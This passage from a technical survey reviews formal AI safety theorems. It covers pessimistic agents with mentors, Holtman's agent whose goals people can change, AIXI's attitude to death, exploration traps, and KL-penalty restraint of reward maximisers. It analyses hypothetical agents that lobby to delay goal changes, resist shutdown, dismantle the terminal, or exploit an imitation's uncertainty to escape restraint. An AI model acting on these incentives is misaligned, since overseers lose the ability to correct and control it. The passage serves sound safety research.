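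Suppose an agent can run a pump fast or slowly (the example is derived from the definitions). A program with weight 0.90 predicts a value of 0.9 for running it fast. Another, with weight 0.08, predicts that running it fast will burst the pump and bring no reward. Both predict 0.6 for running it slowly. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first program and runs the pump fast. With β = 0.95, it considers both. The worst case is then 0 for fast and 0.6 for slow, so the agent runs the pump slowly.

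Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor. In each cycle, the agent draws one environment program and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. The mentor chooses the action if that value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the prior includes the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that every reward the agent actually receives is above some positive minimum. They prove that, for any margin, the agent's value is eventually no more than that margin below the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. As with AIQI, the guarantee does not cover losses from a trap the agent has already entered (derived from the definitions).

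The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as an explosion. It bounds the probability that the agent will ever cause E for the first time through an action of its own:

```
probability  ≤  (1 − β) / w(μ_E)
```

Here μ_E is an environment program that behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and w(μ_E) is its prior weight. The designers do not need to be able to describe E, and nobody has to recognise it when it happens.

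Until E happens, μ_E fits the history exactly as well as the true program, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps μ_E among the programs it considers, unless misleading observations reduce the weight of the true program so far that μ_E drops out. The bound allows for the small probability that this happens. While the agent considers μ_E, any policy that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either finds a policy with a positive worst-case value or leaves the action to the mentor.

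The program μ_E works like the guarded copies in the dogmatic prior, which predict no further reward after any departure from a chosen policy (this comparison and the calculations below are derived from the definitions). The guarded copies kept AIXI from discovering better actions, whereas μ_E keeps the agent from causing disasters while the mentor tries new things. The agent is equally reluctant to cause harmful and useful new events, such as a first explosion or a first cure.

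The required pessimism can be extreme. If μ_E has a weight of 2^-30, keeping the probability below 1% requires β to be within about 10^-11 of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act until the true program has gained weight, but this doesn't change the ratio between the weights of μ_E and the true program. If describing E takes 20 extra bits, μ_E never has more than about a millionth of the true program's weight, and β must still be within about 10^-8 of 1. For any fixed β, there is no protection against events that take too many bits to describe.

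The theorem's limits on computation apply to the environment programs the agent considers and to the test for whether E has happened. If the class contains programs that stay within certain time and memory limits, the test must be quick enough for μ_E to stay within them too. The theorem does not involve other agents with the same limits.

The theorem implies that, with probability approaching 1 as β approaches 1, the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided there is a fast enough test for such actions. But the agent may still choose among the mentor's actions at different rates than the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads brings a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. At every level of pessimism, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. This increases reward here, but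 the same tendency can lead the agent to regularly take an action that the mentor takes very rarely.

The protection applies only to the first time an event happens. Once the mentor has caused a small explosion, the theorem does not limit how many explosions the agent causes, unless they differ from the first in a way that a simple program can describe (derived from the theorem). Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent's policy, but it is tractable only for very simple classes of environment programs.

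### An agent whose goals people can change

BoMAI and the pessimistic agent keep maximising the same reward even if it is a bad measure of what people want. An agent that expects people to change its goal may have a reason to stop them, because the change would lower its score on its current goal. Koen Holtman removes most of this incentive in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. His agent maximises a fixed outer reward that refers to a second reward function, which people can replace through an input terminal.

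In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 per petrol car and 1 per electric car. After six steps, people decide to switch to a new reward function, which gives −2 per petrol car and 1 per electric car. In each step, the agent can build 10 cars of either type, or build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the switch. Without protection, the agent lobbies, and if the lobbying is effective enough, the switch never happens.

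Holtman adds a compensation whenever the reward function changes:

```
outer reward  =  reward under the new function  +  V_old − V_new
```

V_old is the value the agent could achieve from this point if the old function stayed forever, and V_new is the corresponding value for the new one. Suppose 10 steps remain and later rewards count fully. Building petrol cars would bring 200 under the old function, and building electric cars brings 100 under the new one. The compensation is 100, so the agent gets 200 whether or not the switch happens. If it spent one step lobbying, it would lose one petrol car, worth 2, and gain nothing (this calculation is derived from the example).

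Holtman proves two properties. First, the agent always takes the action that would be best if its current reward function never changed. Second, it acts the same way whoever or whatever controls the terminal in future, provided the terminal's signals affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Holtman proves the first property by induction on the number of remaining steps. The compensation is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot affect the choice of action, and it makes the total value equal to the value under the old function.

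The theorems hold for every environment in Holtman's model, and a version of the agent is computable. This version has finite memory, plans a fixed number of steps ahead and learns to predict its environment without a universal prior. It is indifferent to control of the terminal from the moment it starts running, because this indifference depends on how the agent calculates, not on how much it has learned. A guarantee that a robot will never break a vase would also require accurate predictions about vases.

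The agent's indifference has side effects, which Holtman compares to "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, just before the switch, the agent interrupts production to build extra petrol-car equipment that it will never use. In another, it fails to maintain its electric-car equipment, which breaks down after the switch. A penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars solves the second problem, but someone has to think of it in advance.

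Some incentive to manipulate people can also remain. In a second version of the factory, people sabotage the petrol-car equipment if the agent keeps building petrol cars after the switch. The compensation is based on an imagined future in which the agent ignores the switch, so the sabotage reduces the compensation. The agent can then benefit from delaying the switch, and it lobbies if its lobbying power is in a middle range, even though both theorems still hold.

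Holtman's theorems also assume that nobody can damage the computer that runs the agent. He proposes a monitored safety zone around the computer and a penalty for entering it, but the penalty works only if the agent expects to receive it. In his thought experiment, an agent wrongly concludes that a robot painted with pink polka dots can probably enter the zone unnoticed. The agent might also dismantle the terminal for spare parts, because it is indifferent to the terminal's signals but not to its physical components.

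### When missing probability means death

Whether an agent resists being switched off depends partly on how it values the end of its existence. AIXI's prior includes environment programs that stop responding, so the probabilities it gives to all possible next observations can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimated probability of dying. They prove that a value-maximising agent behaves as if death were a permanent state in which every reward is 0.

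Death, which has a value of 0, is the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, but the best if they range from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative and an action leading to certain immediate death is available, the agent takes it.

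Subtracting 1 from every reward can turn an agent that protects itself into one that seeks death. AIXItl requires nonnegative rewards, so it never gains from letting someone end the interaction (derived from the definitions).

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this estimate goes to zero on the history the agent experiences, even if the true risk never falls. Only the agent's own death would favour a dangerous environment program over an otherwise identical safe one, and the agent cannot learn from its death. If the true risk is 10% in each cycle, every cycle the agent survives multiplies the dangerous program's weight relative to the safe one by 0.9, so after 50 cycles this relative weight has fallen to about 0.5% of its original level (derived from the definitions).

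AIXI lowers its estimate of a risk only after taking that risk and surviving, so it can still believe that other actions would kill it. If it always stays away from a cliff, the program in which jumping is fatal and the one in which jumping is safe make the same predictions about its actual history, so their relative weights never change.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. But they acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to end its existence is a significant design problem. Their theorem covers only actions that bring certain and immediate death in a known environment, so it does not establish what such an agent would do to people while looking for a way to die.

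### When missing probability means ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose instead interpreting the missing probability as what the agent does not know about the future. The known probabilities are then consistent with a set of probability distributions, which differ in how they allocate the missing part. To evaluate a policy, they use the Choquet integral, which averages over the known part and assigns the missing part to the worst outcomes that remain possible.

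An example with one cycle remaining shows the difference. The agent can stay where it is or jump. Staying gives a reward of 0.6, and the prior assigns zero probability to every observation after a jump. The second row of the table shows the same example with 1 subtracted from every reward. The table and the next paragraph are derived from the definitions.

| Range of rewards | Stay | Jump, if missing means death | Jump, if missing means ignorance |
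|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

If missing probability means death, the agent stays in the first case and jumps in the second. If it means ignorance, the agent stays in both, because adding a constant to the rewards shifts the worst possible reward along with all the others and so no longer affects the agent's choice. But an agent that always expects the worst when its observations end will also resist being switched off, whichever reward range the designer chooses.

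Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They note that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, since an agent could also assume that the missing part will turn out well. In the example, an optimistic agent would value jumping at 1 or 0 and jump in both cases. They find that the pessimistic version lowers the value function's level of incomputability and includes an earlier definition of value as a special case. These results concern how to define value and do not establish that any agent is safe.

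### Exploring until something goes wrong

An asymptotically optimal agent, whose shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero, has to keep exploring in case an untried action leads to something better, and this is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that if an agent is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment then, under an assumption about its actual environment, it will with probability 1 eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

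The reasoning resembles Orseau's argument against AIXI (this sketch is derived from the definition of asymptotic optimality). Suppose that pressing a red button destroys the agent, and that the best achievable value without pressing it is 0.8. Another computable environment is identical until someone presses the button, after which every reward is 1. An agent that never presses the button there falls short by about 0.2 forever, so to be optimal in the limit it must eventually press it, unless it loses the ability to do so. The two environments return the same observations until the agent presses the button, so it must press it in the real one too.

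The argument works only if the best achievable value stays below the maximum. If the agent could already get the highest possible reward, the second environment would offer nothing better and the agent would not have to test the button. The sketch also applies to agents that choose at random, including Inq, the strongly optimal agent that the same three researchers proposed a year earlier. Inq avoids AIXI's failure to explore, but its exploration makes it dangerous in a world with deadly traps.

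Many theorems about reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about how agents should explore in dangerous environments. They propose an agent called Mentee, which gives up asymptotic optimality and aims only to approach a mentor's performance. Like BoMAI, Mentee explores by deferring to the mentor, so it takes only the exploratory risks the mentor would take. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from doing so.

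### Staying close to an imitation of people

Another way to restrain an agent is to let it maximise reward only while it behaves much like a trusted person. In practice, a program that predicts the person's behaviour has to replace the person. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this replacement can make the restraint unreliable when the program is a Bayesian predictor. They point out that developers of leading language models use the same kind of restraint when they penalise a model for moving too far from one trained only to predict text.

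The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much the agent's behaviour differs from the predictor's. As an example derived from the definitions, suppose the predictor combines many models of a person and gives nearly all its weight to the correct one. It also includes a model that behaves like the person until some new event happens, then maximises reward by any means. If this model takes 100 more bits to describe than the correct one, it has 2^-100 times the weight. Observing the person cannot reduce this ratio, because the event has never happened.

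Once the event happens, the agent can act exactly as the second model predicts, and its total divergence from the predictor is then at most about 100 bits, however long it continues. If the penalty allows an average of 0.1 bits per action, the agent is within that limit after 1,000 actions. But if the real person would take each of these actions with a probability of one in a billion, the agent's divergence from the person would grow by about 30 bits per action and reach 30,000 bits after 1,000 actions.

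The problem therefore arises because the agent can exploit the predictor's uncertainty about what people would do in a new situation, and choose something no person would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues also trained a language model to maximise reward under such a penalty. They found evidence that the problem may be relevant in practice, although they considered the models of the time too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with the stricter "don't do anything I mightn't do", under which the agent should avoid an action whenever it is uncertain whether the person would take it.

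The pessimistic agent's similar guarantee does not have this weakness, because it does not measure distance from an imitation. But it covers only actions that the mentor would never take. If the mentor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking each action, perhaps by mistake, the guarantee rules out no actions (derived from the theorem).

### Does any theorem cover all bounded agents?

The table lists what each theorem compares and whether its agent is computable. It omits Wyeth and Hutter's proposal because that proposal is a definition of value. The computability entries for the last three agents are derived from their definitions.

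| Agent | Measure | Comparison | Main assumption | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | reward per episode; incentive to affect the outside world | a human mentor, for reward only | accurate programs that are not benign need more memory than the true one | no, for the class of all programs |
| Pessimistic agent | value in the limit; probability of causing a new event | the mentor | the prior includes the true environment and the mentor's policy | an approximation exists, but is tractable only for very simple classes |
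| Holtman's agent | effect on its actions of who controls the terminal | the same agent with a different controller | signals affect the world only through the agent | yes, with finite look-ahead |
| Agent that knows its environment | whether it chooses certain death | the same agent with a different range of rewards | some action has a nonzero value | depends on the environment |
| Asymptotically optimal agent | whether something destroys or incapacitates it | the best policy, for value only | the best achievable value stays below the maximum | no, for all computable environments |
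| Agent close to an imitation | divergence from the imitation | the imitation | a new event has a short description | no, if the imitation uses a universal prior |

None of these theorems compares an agent's safety with that of every agent within limits t and l. The results with a mentor come closest, because the mentor can be any policy in the class the agent considers, including a program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle. For each such program, there is a pessimistic agent that eventually achieves at least the same value and is unlikely to be the first to cause a given disaster.

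But this is a different agent for each mentor, whereas Theorem 14 gives a single AIXItl that covers every program within its limits. The rest of this argument is derived from the theorems. A single pessimistic agent would need all the bounded programs as mentors. Many of them would be dangerous, and the safety theorem does not cover disasters that occur while a mentor is choosing the action. To avoid such disasters, someone would first have to determine which programs are safe to follow.
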